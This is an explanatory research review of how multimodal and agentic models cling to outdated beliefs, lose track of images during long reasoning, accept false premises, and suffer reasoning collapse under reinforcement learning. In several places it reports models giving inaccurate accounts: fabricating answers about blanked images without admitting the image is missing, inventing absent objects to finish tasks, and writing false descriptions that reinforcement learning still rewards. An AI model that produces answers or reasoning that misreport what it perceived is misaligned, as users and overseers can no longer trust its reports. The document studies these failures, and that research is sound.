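Here π is the model, B the previous belief, a the last action and oₜ the new observation, which was supposed to come after the estimate. The prompts also put the observation before the estimate. Once the observation has arrived, the agent writes what it expected to see and what it saw in a single field, so it can adjust its stated expectation to fit the observation.

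The paper's measurements suggest that this happens. Anticipating the result made the agents' beliefs less accurate without the remedy, but with it, their beliefs moved toward the truth as soon as they wrote their estimates, before the verification step. If the method works, it may be because it makes the agent reread the observation, not because a forecast has failed. Having the agent write its estimate at the end of the previous turn would settle which explanation is right.

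### The same rooms in words and in pictures

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, compared text with images directly. They generated sets of three connected rooms with twelve objects, each in a text version and an image version. When the agent looks ahead, it receives either a line such as "chair is front-left and near" or a rendered picture of the same view. Its only task is to map the rooms by moving and turning.

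At each step, the model must write two maps as structured text. A local map of what is in view now tests perception. A global map, which gives the position and orientation of every object seen so far, tests the belief that the agent has built up.

After the exploration, the researchers secretly move or turn four objects. The agent keeps its memory of the first visit, explores again, and has to identify the changes. For a moved object, they compute

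position inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

The angle θ is between two arrows drawn from the object's true new position, one to where the agent used to place the object and one to where it places it now. The distance between those two believed positions is d, and σ is the agent's typical error on objects that did not move. Suppose a chair has moved four squares east and σ is one square. If the agent's belief doesn't move, the score is 1. If it moves one square east, the score is 0.61, and if it moves three squares, 0.01. When the agent's errors are in random directions, the scores average about zero.

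The measure for turned objects is simpler. It is the share for which the agent gives the same facing as before.

| Model and world | Position inertia | Facing inertia | Moves identified | Turns identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 12.5% | 5.5% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 34.7% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 5.7% | 7.9% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 14.4% | 51.1% | 82.5% | 23.9% |

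The last two columns use the F1 score, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms. Both models found nearly every change in the text version. In the image version, GPT-5.2 took about six more steps after seeing the last changed object, compared with about half a step in the text version.

### Why orientation was hardest to revise

The models could hardly tell which way an object was facing in images, and a model that cannot see this will not notice when someone turns the object. When an object first came into view, GPT-5.2 gave the right facing 33.5% of the time in images and Gemini 3 Pro 43.8%, while guessing among the four possible directions would give 25%. Both models were almost perfect at judging facing in text, and they scored about 70% for position in images.

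This makes the facing figures poor evidence of inertia. After its first exploration in images, GPT-5.2 had the right facing for only about 20% of objects, so most of the "outdated" beliefs had never been true. Fresh guesses would repeat the old answer one time in four, far below the 68.9% reported. But a model might also misread the second view in the same way as the first. A model that answered "north" for every chair would score 100% for inertia without remembering anything. Showing the changed room to the same model with no history would test this. If it still gave the old facing, the error would come from perception.

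The position figures are better evidence, because ordinary misjudgments would not tend to favor the object's old location. But an agent that fails to recognize a moved object will also leave it at its old position on the map. The gap has probably narrowed, since much of it comes from perception and both models are now several generations old.

The low inertia in text seems to conflict with the ALFWorld results. The models in *Theory of Space* were much larger than the trained ALFWorld agents, which may explain the difference. They also had instructions to look for changes, whereas an ALFWorld agent looking for a knife has no particular reason to question its beliefs.

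### Outdated notes beside a current map

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) suggests that the instruction agents are given affects whether they keep outdated beliefs. In the ice-crossing game FrozenLake, Sun and Zhang gave agents a note about each of the 64 squares, such as "SAFE at (2,5)", and then changed some squares. The agents always had the full current map as well. In the main condition, about 14% of the notes were out of date. The table shows how often agents died when the map was given as text.

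| Model | No notes | Unchecked notes | Notes checked in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to find the outdated notes by comparing the notes with the map, it scored above 0.91 out of 1. But when it had to cross the ice with the same notes and map, it often walked into a hole, on average after 8.5 moves. It could make the comparison, but did not do so reliably while pursuing another goal.

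Checking worked better in small batches. Asking GPT-4o to review all 64 notes at once reduced its deaths only to 66.0%, while asking it to review ten at a time reduced them to 31.6%. Even with small batches, GPT-4o still stepped into holes after the check had removed the false note about them.

These notes came from the researchers, so the agents may have been trusting a source they considered reliable rather than keeping a conclusion of their own. Qwen3.6-Plus was barely affected, so not all models share this weakness.

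### Three explanations for one false sentence

An agent that describes a scene as it used to be may have failed to perceive the change, perceived it without updating its belief, or updated its belief internally but still written the old description. The reasoning trace can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better vision helps when the agent missed the change, and a checking step helps when it perceived the change but kept its old belief. When it updated its belief but wrote the old description anyway, training it to report what it has registered helps.

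Researchers often mistake perceptual errors for failures of memory. *SpaMEM* (2026), a test of spatial memory, criticizes earlier work for this and suggests that the main bottleneck is often the initial reading of the scene. Results from GLM-5.1 show how hard the two are to tell apart. With a text map, the model identified outdated notes well, but with a picture of the same map its score fell to 0.067. It flagged 4.5% of the "safe" notes about squares that had become deadly holes and 5.0% of those about squares that were still safe, so the picture had practically no effect on which notes it flagged. Its explanations remained fluent, and in 6,400 judgments it never used words such as "uncertain" or "not sure".

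GLM-5.1 flagged notes at a constant rate, and Sun and Zhang conclude that it could read the squares but gave the notes more weight. They argue that a model that had trouble reading the image would give more erratic answers, but a model that got nothing useful from the image would also flag notes at a constant rate. Qwen3.6-Plus read the same images well, which shows that they were legible but not that GLM-5.1 could read them. Asking GLM-5.1 to name the squares without any notes would have been a better test.

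In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tried to make perception easy by having agents identify handwritten digits, which the models read almost perfectly when they see the whole image. The agents could see only a small window at a time, and they often kept an early wrong guess after later glimpses contradicted it. This points to a failure to update, though a fragment of a digit is harder to read than the whole. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found something similar within single images, where models often directed attention to the right region and still answered wrongly, but attention to a region does not prove that a model recognized what was there.

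Detecting a belief that a model never writes down requires looking inside the model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activations of three open models playing text games. In four of five tests, the classifiers identified these facts more accurately than the models did when asked directly. The models thus had information that they failed to report, although a classifier can also pick up information that a model never uses.

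The internal estimates also showed inertia. Early in a game, they changed by about the right amount after each observation, but as the game went on, the changes became too small. In the earlier mug example, failing to find the mug in the kitchen should lower the chance that it is there from 1/2 to 1/6. An agent that updated by half the correct amount in log-odds would lower it only to about 0.31.

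*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced pictures with black rectangles and asked nine open models the original questions. It estimated whether a model had registered the change by measuring how much more likely the model became to produce sentences such as "The image is completely black."

| Response to the black image | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Did not register the change | 5.6% |
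| Registered it, but the answer hardly depended on the image | 18.6% |
| Registered it and was affected by it, but still made up an answer | 28.1% |
| Refused, or said that the image was blank | 47.8% |

In the third group, 80% of the answers contained no sign that the picture was missing. A reader would have concluded that the model had not detected the change. The newer Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98% of cases, so the behaviour is not inevitable. Noticing that a whole picture is missing is much easier than noticing that one chair has turned, and these models answered single questions rather than acting over many turns.

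The maps in *Theory of Space* may have the same limitation. Models given the true map answered about 95% of the spatial questions correctly, so the format could hold the information they needed. But models scored slightly lower when they wrote their own map before answering than when they answered without writing one. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models know more about the rooms than their maps contain. Some of the measured inertia could therefore come from models registering a change but not writing it down.

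### When an old belief should survive

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *Theory of Space*, models often replaced a correct entry in their map with a wrong one. From one turn to the next, GPT-5.2's estimate of where an already seen object was got worse in about 44% of checks in the image version and 32% in the text version. These figures include even small slips, so many of the errors may have been minor. Still, a fix that only made agents revise their beliefs more readily would risk making this problem worse.

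How far an agent should revise a belief depends on how reliable the new observation is. A line of text that mentions a knife is nearly conclusive, but a camera can fail to detect a knife that is there. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that remembers where it has seen objects. In three test situations, a simpler method sent the robot toward an outdated memory every time.

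Their own method treats repeated failures to find an object as evidence against the memory, but gives less weight to failures that are likely to share a cause, such as several looks from the same bad angle. Once enough evidence builds up, the robot stops heading for the remembered location and explores elsewhere. It does not conclude that the object is gone, and it can restore the memory if it sees the object again.

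## Why can reasoning drift from the image while staying fluent?

An agent that has lost track of a scene can go on writing good sentences, because fluency doesn't depend on being right. A language model produces text one token at a time, and Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, write the process as a product of probabilities:

P(Y | I, Q) = P(y₁ | I, Q) × P(y₂ | I, Q, y₁) × P(y₃ | I, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

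The model writes its reasoning and answer one token at a time. The probability of each token depends on the image, the question, and everything the model has written so far, true or false, so a false sentence becomes evidence for the next one.

In one example, a model is given a picture of coloured shapes. It describes a blue sphere that isn't there and counts it, giving a total of five spheres that follows from the description. To correct the mistake, the model would have to rely on the image over the text it has already written, but a continuation that contradicts earlier text is usually less likely than one that agrees with it.

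### How attention to the image changes

To produce each token, a model draws on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which gives them weights that add up to one. An image enters the model as hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the sum of their weights is the image's share of attention. Researchers often cite a fall in this share as evidence of visual forgetting, in which a model uses the image less as its reasoning gets longer.

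*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The reasoning models did worse across five tests of perception. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the instruction, and longer reasoning strengthened this shift. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tracked Vision-R1 through only one maths problem, picked at random, and found that the share of attention going to the image fell almost to nothing.

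Averages over whole benchmarks show the same decline. Chen and colleagues found it on LogicVista, a set of visual logic puzzles, and on MMStar, a more general test. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) measured eight open models on four benchmarks and found that the image's share peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while the share going to the model's own text kept rising.

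### Dilution

Part of such a fall occurs simply because the text gets longer. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and a model gives every token equal weight. Once the model has written 100 tokens, the image receives 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91%, of the model's attention. Once it has written 4,000, the image receives 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 20%, even though each image token still gets as much weight as each text token. A falling share alone therefore doesn't prove that the model is ignoring the image.

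Dilution is not the whole explanation, though. Dilution alone would make the image's share of attention fall from the first token, but Sammani and Deligiannis saw an early peak. It would also shrink the instruction's share, because the instruction has a fixed length, but the instruction gained attention in Liu and colleagues' example of excessive reasoning.

A more direct measure is how much the image changes what the model writes next. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, compared a model's predictions with the image visible (p) and masked (q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

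D = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))

The sum runs over every possible next token y. If the model gives "red" a 90% chance with the image and 30% without it, and "blue" the rest, D is 0.79. If the image doesn't change the probabilities, D is zero.

On a sample of 500 problems, D fell toward zero faster in traces that led to wrong answers. Attention followed much the same course in right and wrong traces, so it could not be used to distinguish them. The faster drop in D doesn't prove that forgetting caused the errors. If a model cannot read a picture in the first place, masking the picture will make little difference, and the answer will probably be wrong anyway.

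Chen and colleagues found that attention to the image declined less in correct answers than in incorrect ones. But they measured attention only in the model's last layer, where the image may have little effect on the answer. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image from the last five layers of their models, accuracy hardly changed. Removing it from the last fifteen layers cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score on WeMath, a maths benchmark, from 72.3% to 52.1%.

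### Taking the image away

Another way to test whether a model still needs the image is to remove it partway through the reasoning. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with QVQ-72B in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, using maths questions that the model couldn't answer from the text alone. They cut off its reasoning at various points, deleted the image, and had it continue from what it had already written. Removing the image halfway lowered its score only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it near the start lowered it by about 20 points.

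Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages, but by then it may have written down what it needed from the image. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) treats reasoning as a cache of visual information, and found that a cache of images worked better than one of written descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions lose some detail. Someone who has copied the numbers from a chart can usually do without the chart, unless they copied a number wrongly. A model that has made such an error needs the image to discover it, and average accuracy doesn't show whether the model would use the image for that. A better test would be to plant a false description in the reasoning trace and compare the model's answers with and without the image.

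Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the image after a fixed number of tokens:

| Image deleted | Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 51.6% | 73.8% |
| After 50 tokens | 64.6% | 27.9% | 73.9% |
| After 100 tokens | 69.9% | 35.5% | 73.6% |
| After 200 tokens | 71.7% | 46.0% | 73.9% |
| After 300 tokens | 72.0% | 47.5% | 73.8% |

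They conclude that models depend much less on the image after about 200 tokens. However, deleting the image cannot affect an answer that the model has already finished. The prompts asked for brief reasoning, and the related Qwen3-VL-4B averaged only 109 tokens on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations. On the logic puzzles, the 32B model still lost four points when the image was removed after 300 tokens.

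The two experiments also removed different things. Sammani and Deligiannis kept the model's internal representations of the text it had written while the image was visible, and these could still carry visual information. Sun and colleagues cleared them, so their model could use only its words. The small loss they found is therefore better evidence that the words held most of what the model needed.

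### Showing the image again

If forgetting the image causes errors, showing it again should prevent some of them. Tian and colleagues tested this by inserting the image at four points in the reasoning. In a separate condition, they inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image" instead. Attention to the image rose sharply in both conditions. Across four benchmarks, Vision-R1 averaged 50.4% with neither insertion, 51.0% with the sentences and 51.7% with the repeated image.

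These gains are small compared with the number of errors that forgetting might explain. When Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's mistakes, 55% were perception errors and 33% were logic errors. Stopping the model earlier would have given the right answer in 32% of the perception errors. This is a high estimate of forgetting, because it includes every case where the model would have answered correctly at even one earlier point, perhaps by luck. Most of the perception errors probably occurred because the model misread the image at the start, or looked again and still relied on its text.

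Longer reasoning isn't always harmful. In Tian and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose during the early stages and then levelled off, falling just over two points from its peak on the benchmarks that rely most on vision. Liu and colleagues found that longer reasoning tended to help on MathVista, a maths benchmark, while short or moderate reasoning worked best for perception tasks. When they kept the reasoning format but left it empty, models did worse on both kinds of task.

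Sun and colleagues trained a model to look at the image again halfway through its reasoning, and report a 3.4-point gain over the previous best average on five maths benchmarks. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second look. When Gong and colleagues compared models built on the same base, the model from Sun and colleagues averaged 29.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 33.5% for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

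### Rewarding use of the image

Training can also reward a model for continuing to use the image without showing it again. Remember-R1 adds three rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The vocabulary reward is for naming things that are in the picture, with more credit for naming them late in the trace. The region reward is for attending to the parts of the image that matter to the question. The memory reward is for keeping up attention to the image as a whole:

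memory reward = 1 + (image's share at the end − image's share at the start)

Chen and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. These are the average scores of their smaller model on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 52.4 |
| Correct answers only | 54.8 |
| All rewards | 57.6 |
| All except vocabulary | 55.9 |
| All except region | 55.5 |
| All except memory | 56.5 |

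The three visual rewards together added 2.8 points to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. The memory reward, which directly targets the falling share, made the least difference. Dilution may be one reason. With the shares from the earlier example, this reward would drop to 1 + 0.20 − 0.91, or 0.29, for a model that always gave every token equal weight, and the model could raise it just by writing less. Attention still declined after training, but more slowly.

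The vocabulary reward has a different weakness, which is that it checks for matching words but not whether the sentence is true. In a picture with a blue cube and a red sphere, a trace that mentioned a nonexistent blue sphere could earn credit for both "blue" and "sphere". Some of the overall gain may also come from the extra information in the annotations. A larger model that was given the correct answer marked the relevant regions, and the model trained only on answers didn't have these annotations.

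Gong and colleagues rewarded the divergence D at the points where the model was least certain what to write next. Many of these were words such as "examine" and "reconsider", which direct the next step of reasoning. Adding this reward raised a small model's average from 41.5% to 43.0%. On a version that wrote about 6,000 tokens per answer, their full method scored 45.3%, against 42.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the benefit wasn't limited to short traces. But training collapsed when they made the visual reward too strong, so making a model more sensitive to an image doesn't necessarily make it read the image better.

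Tian and colleagues interrupt the reasoning trace during training and have the model judge claims about the image, some of them false. Their model averaged 51.1% on maths benchmarks and 63.1% on general ones, against 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. The larger gain on general benchmarks is consistent with the idea that training improved the model's perception of images, although the two models also differed in their training data.

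### When the question assumes something false

A question's wording can mislead a model, just as the model's own text can. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, asked models about 258 photographs. For each photograph, they chose an object that was present, such as a newspaper, and a similar one that was absent, such as a magazine. They asked directly whether each object was there, and also asked questions that assumed the absent object was there, such as where it was. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models they tested both with and without reasoning.

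| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Question assuming an unrelated absent object | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Question assuming the magazine | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning slightly improved the answers to the direct question about the magazine, but it cost about 21 points when the question assumed that the magazine was there. If reasoning simply made models forget the image, it should have hurt both, unless the traces for the direct question were much shorter. A likelier explanation is that the models took the premise as given and looked for evidence to fit it. (Some of these answers may be less foolish than they seem, because a person who asks where the magazine is may well mean the newspaper.)

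### Agents told to use absent objects

Something similar happens in planning. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh et al., 2025) gave 12 models household tasks and a list of the objects in a simulated home. In one condition, everything needed for the task was missing. One model had to wash clothes in a scene with a table, a cupboard and a plate. It wrote that the washing machine wasn't listed but that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it", and decided to include it. Another model wrote that a missing television was "a problem" and that it wasn't sure what to do, then planned to have the television on.

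These models detected the evidence but did not follow it in their reasoning. Visual forgetting cannot be the cause, because the scene was given as a short list in words. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on whether the task needs the missing object. The figures are the share of absent objects that appeared in its plans for one of the two simulators.

| Problem with the task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
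|---|---|---|
| It mentions an absent object that it doesn't need | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| A needed object is missing | 39.0% | 50.9% |
| Every needed object is missing | 47.1% | 61.9% |

Reasoning helped the model discard an irrelevant detail, but made it more likely to invent something the task required. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that models trained to complete tasks have not learned to refuse them. Even when they told three smaller models exactly which objects were missing, 25% to 42% of those objects still appeared in the revised plans.

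A plan can be absurd even when it doesn't invent any objects. One model turned on the shower because there was no washing machine. Another correctly wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then decided to pick up some clothes. All these models are several generations old, and the main tests contained no pictures. In a small test with pictures, three vision-language models mentioned absent objects somewhat more often when they saw the scene than when they read a list of its objects, and least often when they had both.

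A robot can also act on a missing object without any faulty reasoning. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), testers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still reached for its usual place. It made nearly the same movements when its instruction was a meaningless string of letters, so it was probably repeating a movement from training. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compared normal runs with runs in which something the instruction required was false or impossible. When the normal run succeeded and the other failed, every model's first 20 actions were similar in both runs.

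Rejecting a premise is harder when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. In *VLN-NF* (2026), an agent must explore before it can conclude that an object is absent. Simply giving an agent the option to answer "not found" could make it give up too early. Its answer might then be correct even though it hasn't seen enough to support it.

### From one image to many

None of the forgetting experiments let a model act and see the result. An agent gets a new image every turn, which should help in the same way as showing the old image again. A short trace in VAGEN's format also gives the model little time to forget the image. An agent that writes thousands of tokens before each move is closer to the models in these experiments.

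But over a long episode, the newest image also competes with older images for attention. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and the agent keeps them all. If every token gets equal weight, the images together get 91% of attention after 20 turns, the same as after one. But the newest image gets only 1,000 ÷ 22,000, or less than 5%. An agent could therefore give most of its attention to images and still rely on outdated ones. Masking only the newest image and checking whether the state description changes would reveal this.

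The agent's earlier mistakes may also remain in its history, along with any false premise in the instruction. A new image corrects them only if the agent relies on it over the text, and belief inertia can prevent that. More images would help even less under template collapse, when the agent's reasoning no longer depends on its input.

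## How can reinforcement learning make reasoning independent of the observation?

A game such as Sokoban receives only the agent's moves, so a false description of the board can earn as much reward as a true one. If the box is directly below the player and the target is directly below the box, the agent can write that the box is to the left and still earn the full reward, as long as it ends its reasoning with "Down".

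The probability of a model's output has two parts. For an input x, a trace z and an action a, the model π gives

log π(z, a | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(a | x, z)

Training adjusts both the description and the move in proportion to the advantage, the amount by which the reward exceeded the average for that input. If false descriptions usually lead to bad moves, training makes those descriptions rarer, but only to the extent that the agent's moves depend on what it writes. If the agent would make the same moves whatever it wrote, true and false descriptions have the same expected advantage, and training favors neither.

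*VLA-Thinker* (2026), a model for controlling robots, learns from task success and a small reward for following the required format, with no reward for correct reasoning. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) argues that rewarding only the final answer can discourage a model from looking carefully. When a model's first encoding of an image loses a detail, the model could zoom in to recover it, but each extra step can go wrong, so inventing a plausible detail may be an easier way to earn the reward.

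### Right box, wrong object

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, measured this problem in single photographs from head-mounted cameras. A model reads a request such as "I need to sit down", reasons about it, and draws a box around a suitable object. The reward depends on how well the box overlaps the correct one, so the model loses no reward for reasoning about the wrong object if the box is right.

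After 500 steps of this training, the number of correct boxes on 10,000 test items rose from 6,136 to 6,273. Among the correct boxes, the share with the wrong object name rose from 6.5% to 7.9%. Of the 539 boxes that the model got right only after training, 85 (15.8%) had the wrong name.

Sun and colleagues' comparison of the 15.8% with the earlier 6.5% exaggerates the effect, because the newly corrected boxes probably come from harder pictures, and the model may have had the wrong name for those objects all along. Their other counts allow a cleaner estimate. After training, 229 items had a correct box with a wrong name that had not shown this mismatch before. Of these, 85 had newly corrected boxes. In the other 144, the box was right both times and a correct name became wrong. Another 132 items had the mismatch only before training, because the model later either corrected the name or got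 the box wrong. The names come from a label in the answer, so they are a proxy for the content of the trace.

Rewarding the trace as well as the box, rather than the box alone, raised the share of correct names somewhat, from 83.7% to 86.6% on ordinary requests and from 71.5% to 75.0% on unusual ones. The team added one reward for traces that made the correct answer more probable, and another that tied this score to the accuracy of the model's own box.

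### Thought collapse

Training agents over many turns can damage their reasoning much more. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, March 2025) described the problem using a card game, Points24. The agent sees four cards and builds a formula that equals 24, adding one number or symbol per turn. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses a point for a wrong formula or an illegal move. The team also used ALFWorld, the household simulation, but removed its text descriptions so that the agents had to rely on images.

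When they trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model on these rewards alone, its reasoning became repetitive, incomplete and unrelated to the state. They call this "thought collapse". In Points24, the agent averaged about a dozen illegal moves per game.

In one printed game, the agent made only illegal moves for seven turns, so neither the cards nor the formula changed. Yet its traces listed five different hands, such as 10, 7, 6, 2 and then 10, 6, 5, 8. Most of the traces proposed a formula of the form (10 − a) × (b + c), as if the agent were choosing cards to suit the formula. In an ALFWorld example, the agent had to put a keychain in a safe, but it kept writing that the image was unhelpful and chose "look" on eight of ten turns.

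A larger model and more training did not prevent the collapse. The 13-billion-parameter version declined in much the same way, and so did both models when the researchers doubled training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Both models are small by current standards, so a much larger one might still avoid the collapse. Collapse rarely occurred in three simpler card games with fewer possible moves and shorter episodes. In those games, the final reward gives an agent more information about each choice.

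### Correcting the thoughts

GTR proposes a remedy of the same name. GPT-4o checks every trace during training to see whether the agent has read the cards correctly, whether its formula works, and whether the next move follows. If any check fails, GPT-4o rewrites the trace. The agent learns to imitate the corrected traces while reinforcement learning continues to train its actions.

| Agent | Points24 | ALFWorld, images only |
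|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 6% |
| Trained on task rewards only | 2.5% | 4% |
| Trained to imitate corrected traces only | 11.0% | not reported |
| GTR | 17.5% | 17% |

GTR also solved more of the card games than GPT-4o did with its formula-finding tool (13.5%), so the agent learned something beyond what its corrector could do alone. Gradually reducing the weight on imitating the corrections shrank the gains, and the agent's reasoning showed signs of collapsing again.

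These results don't show that accurate descriptions caused the improvement. The corrected traces also told the agent which number or symbol to add next, which GPT-4o worked out using a program that lists every valid formula. Without the program, its corrections did not improve performance. Correcting only the list of cards and not the plan would have shown how much the descriptions mattered.

A follow-up from the same group makes it less likely that outside knowledge explains all of GTR's gains. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces GPT-4o with a teacher made by merging earlier versions of the agent. The agent was a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had already learned from solved examples and won 22.0% of card games. Training on task rewards alone reduced this to 3.5%, while the original GTR method raised it to 44.5% and the best version of GTR-Turbo to 53.5%. The gains were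 smaller in ALFWorld, where the best success rate during training was 8% with task rewards alone, 16% with GTR and 15% with the best version of GTR-Turbo.

But a weak outside corrector helped little. With LLaVA as the agent, the success rate in Points24 was 6.5% with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen corrector and 0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Merging may work because it preserves abilities the agent had before its reasoning deteriorated.

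Standard reinforcement learning does not always cause collapse. On a set of phone-control tasks, a newer Qwen3-VL-8B agent trained this way succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GTR-Turbo. A judge model, GPT-5.2, gave the first agent's reasoning traces an average score of 3.26 and GTR-Turbo's 3.93. Wei and colleagues had the judge combine factual correctness, logic and coherence into a single score, so the scores don't show how often either agent described the screen correctly.

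### Variety without dependence

The agents in GTR's experiments visibly failed. In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), Wang, Gui and colleagues looked for a less obvious problem called template collapse, in which the reasoning stays varied but ignores the input. Most of their agents were text models playing games such as Sokoban or solving maths problems, but they also tested a vision-language model.

Researchers often monitor reasoning during training by its entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. If a model has n equally likely things to write, the entropy is log₂ n bits. With X for everything in the model's input and Z for its trace, the total entropy splits into two parts:

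H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) is the conditional entropy, or how much the traces vary when the input stays the same. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, or how much a trace reveals about which input produced it. Wang and colleagues use these two quantities to define four regimes:

| | Traces depend on the input | Traces hardly depend on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Varied traces for the same input | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
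| Similar traces for the same input | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The card player listed five hands for one set of cards, which resembles template collapse. GTR's general description is closer to low-entropy collapse because it emphasizes lost variety.

Entropy can mislead. Suppose a box is equally likely to be above, below, left or right of the player. One policy writes a distinct sentence for each position. A second ignores the board and picks at random among the same four sentences. A third follows the first policy half the time and the second policy the other half.

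| Policy | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct sentence for each position | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A random stock sentence | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Half of each | 2 bits | 1.55 bits | 0.45 bits |

All three policies have the same total entropy. Conditional entropy is highest for the policy whose reasoning doesn't depend on the board, so a researcher who took high conditional entropy as a sign of healthy reasoning would prefer the worst policy. In the third policy, using stock sentences only half the time removes more than three-quarters of the mutual information between the reasoning and the board.

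### Which input did the trace come from?

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test:

1. Take a batch of inputs and the traces that the model wrote for them.
2. Pair each trace with every input in the batch, and calculate how probable the model finds that trace given that input.
3. Count how often the trace is most probable with the input that actually produced it.

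If the traces don't depend on the input, the test is right only by chance, or 1.56% of the time with 64 inputs. A second version of the test measures how much more probable a trace is given its own input than it is on average across all the inputs in the batch.

In unfiltered training runs, the matching score fell before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high, so the test might give early warning of a drop in task success. Checking the format would not have helped, because some runs kept almost perfect formatting while their traces contained little information about the input.

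Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the correlations for entropy were between about −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The estimate therefore predicted success better than entropy did, but only roughly. Some of the runs used the team's own remedy, which tends to raise both success and mutual information, so the correlation may partly reflect the remedy's effects.

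One exception to the general pattern suggests that an agent can get better at a game while its traces become less informative about it. When training kept every Sokoban puzzle but used only half of the attempts, chosen for their contrasting rewards, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Low reward variance as the proposed cause

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them earn the same reward, the comparison does not favor any trace. But the training objective usually also contains two regularization terms, which apply regardless of reward. A Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, and an entropy bonus encourages variety.

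Wang and colleagues propose that when rewards hardly differ, these terms dominate. They prove a limit on the size of the task gradient, meaning the change in the model that the reward calls for:

‖task gradient‖ ≤ √(reward variance) × C

C depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in its parameters. If a success earns 1 point and a failure 0, the square root of the variance is 0.5 when eight of sixteen attempts succeed and 0.24 when only one does, so the limit is about half as high for the same C. When all sixteen fail, the square root of the variance is zero, and only regularization remains.

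The team sorted problems into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew with the variance, as expected, while the regularization gradient was about the same in every group.

They then trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the problems in every batch:

| Problems used for training | Task success | Mutual information estimate |
|---|---|---|
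| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This is good evidence that reward variance affects both success and dependence on the input, but it doesn't establish that regularization makes the traces generic. The Kullback–Leibler penalty ignores reward, but it pulls the model toward a reference model whose traces may depend heavily on the input. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model stays close enough to the reference, its mutual information also stays close to the reference's.

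The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause because it directly rewards varied outputs for each input, and mutual information falls whenever conditional entropy rises by more than total entropy. But in one comparison, mutual information stayed stable in runs that used entropy or Kullback–Leibler regularization as a remedy, while it fell in the unfiltered baseline. This result is hard to reconcile with regularization being the main cause.

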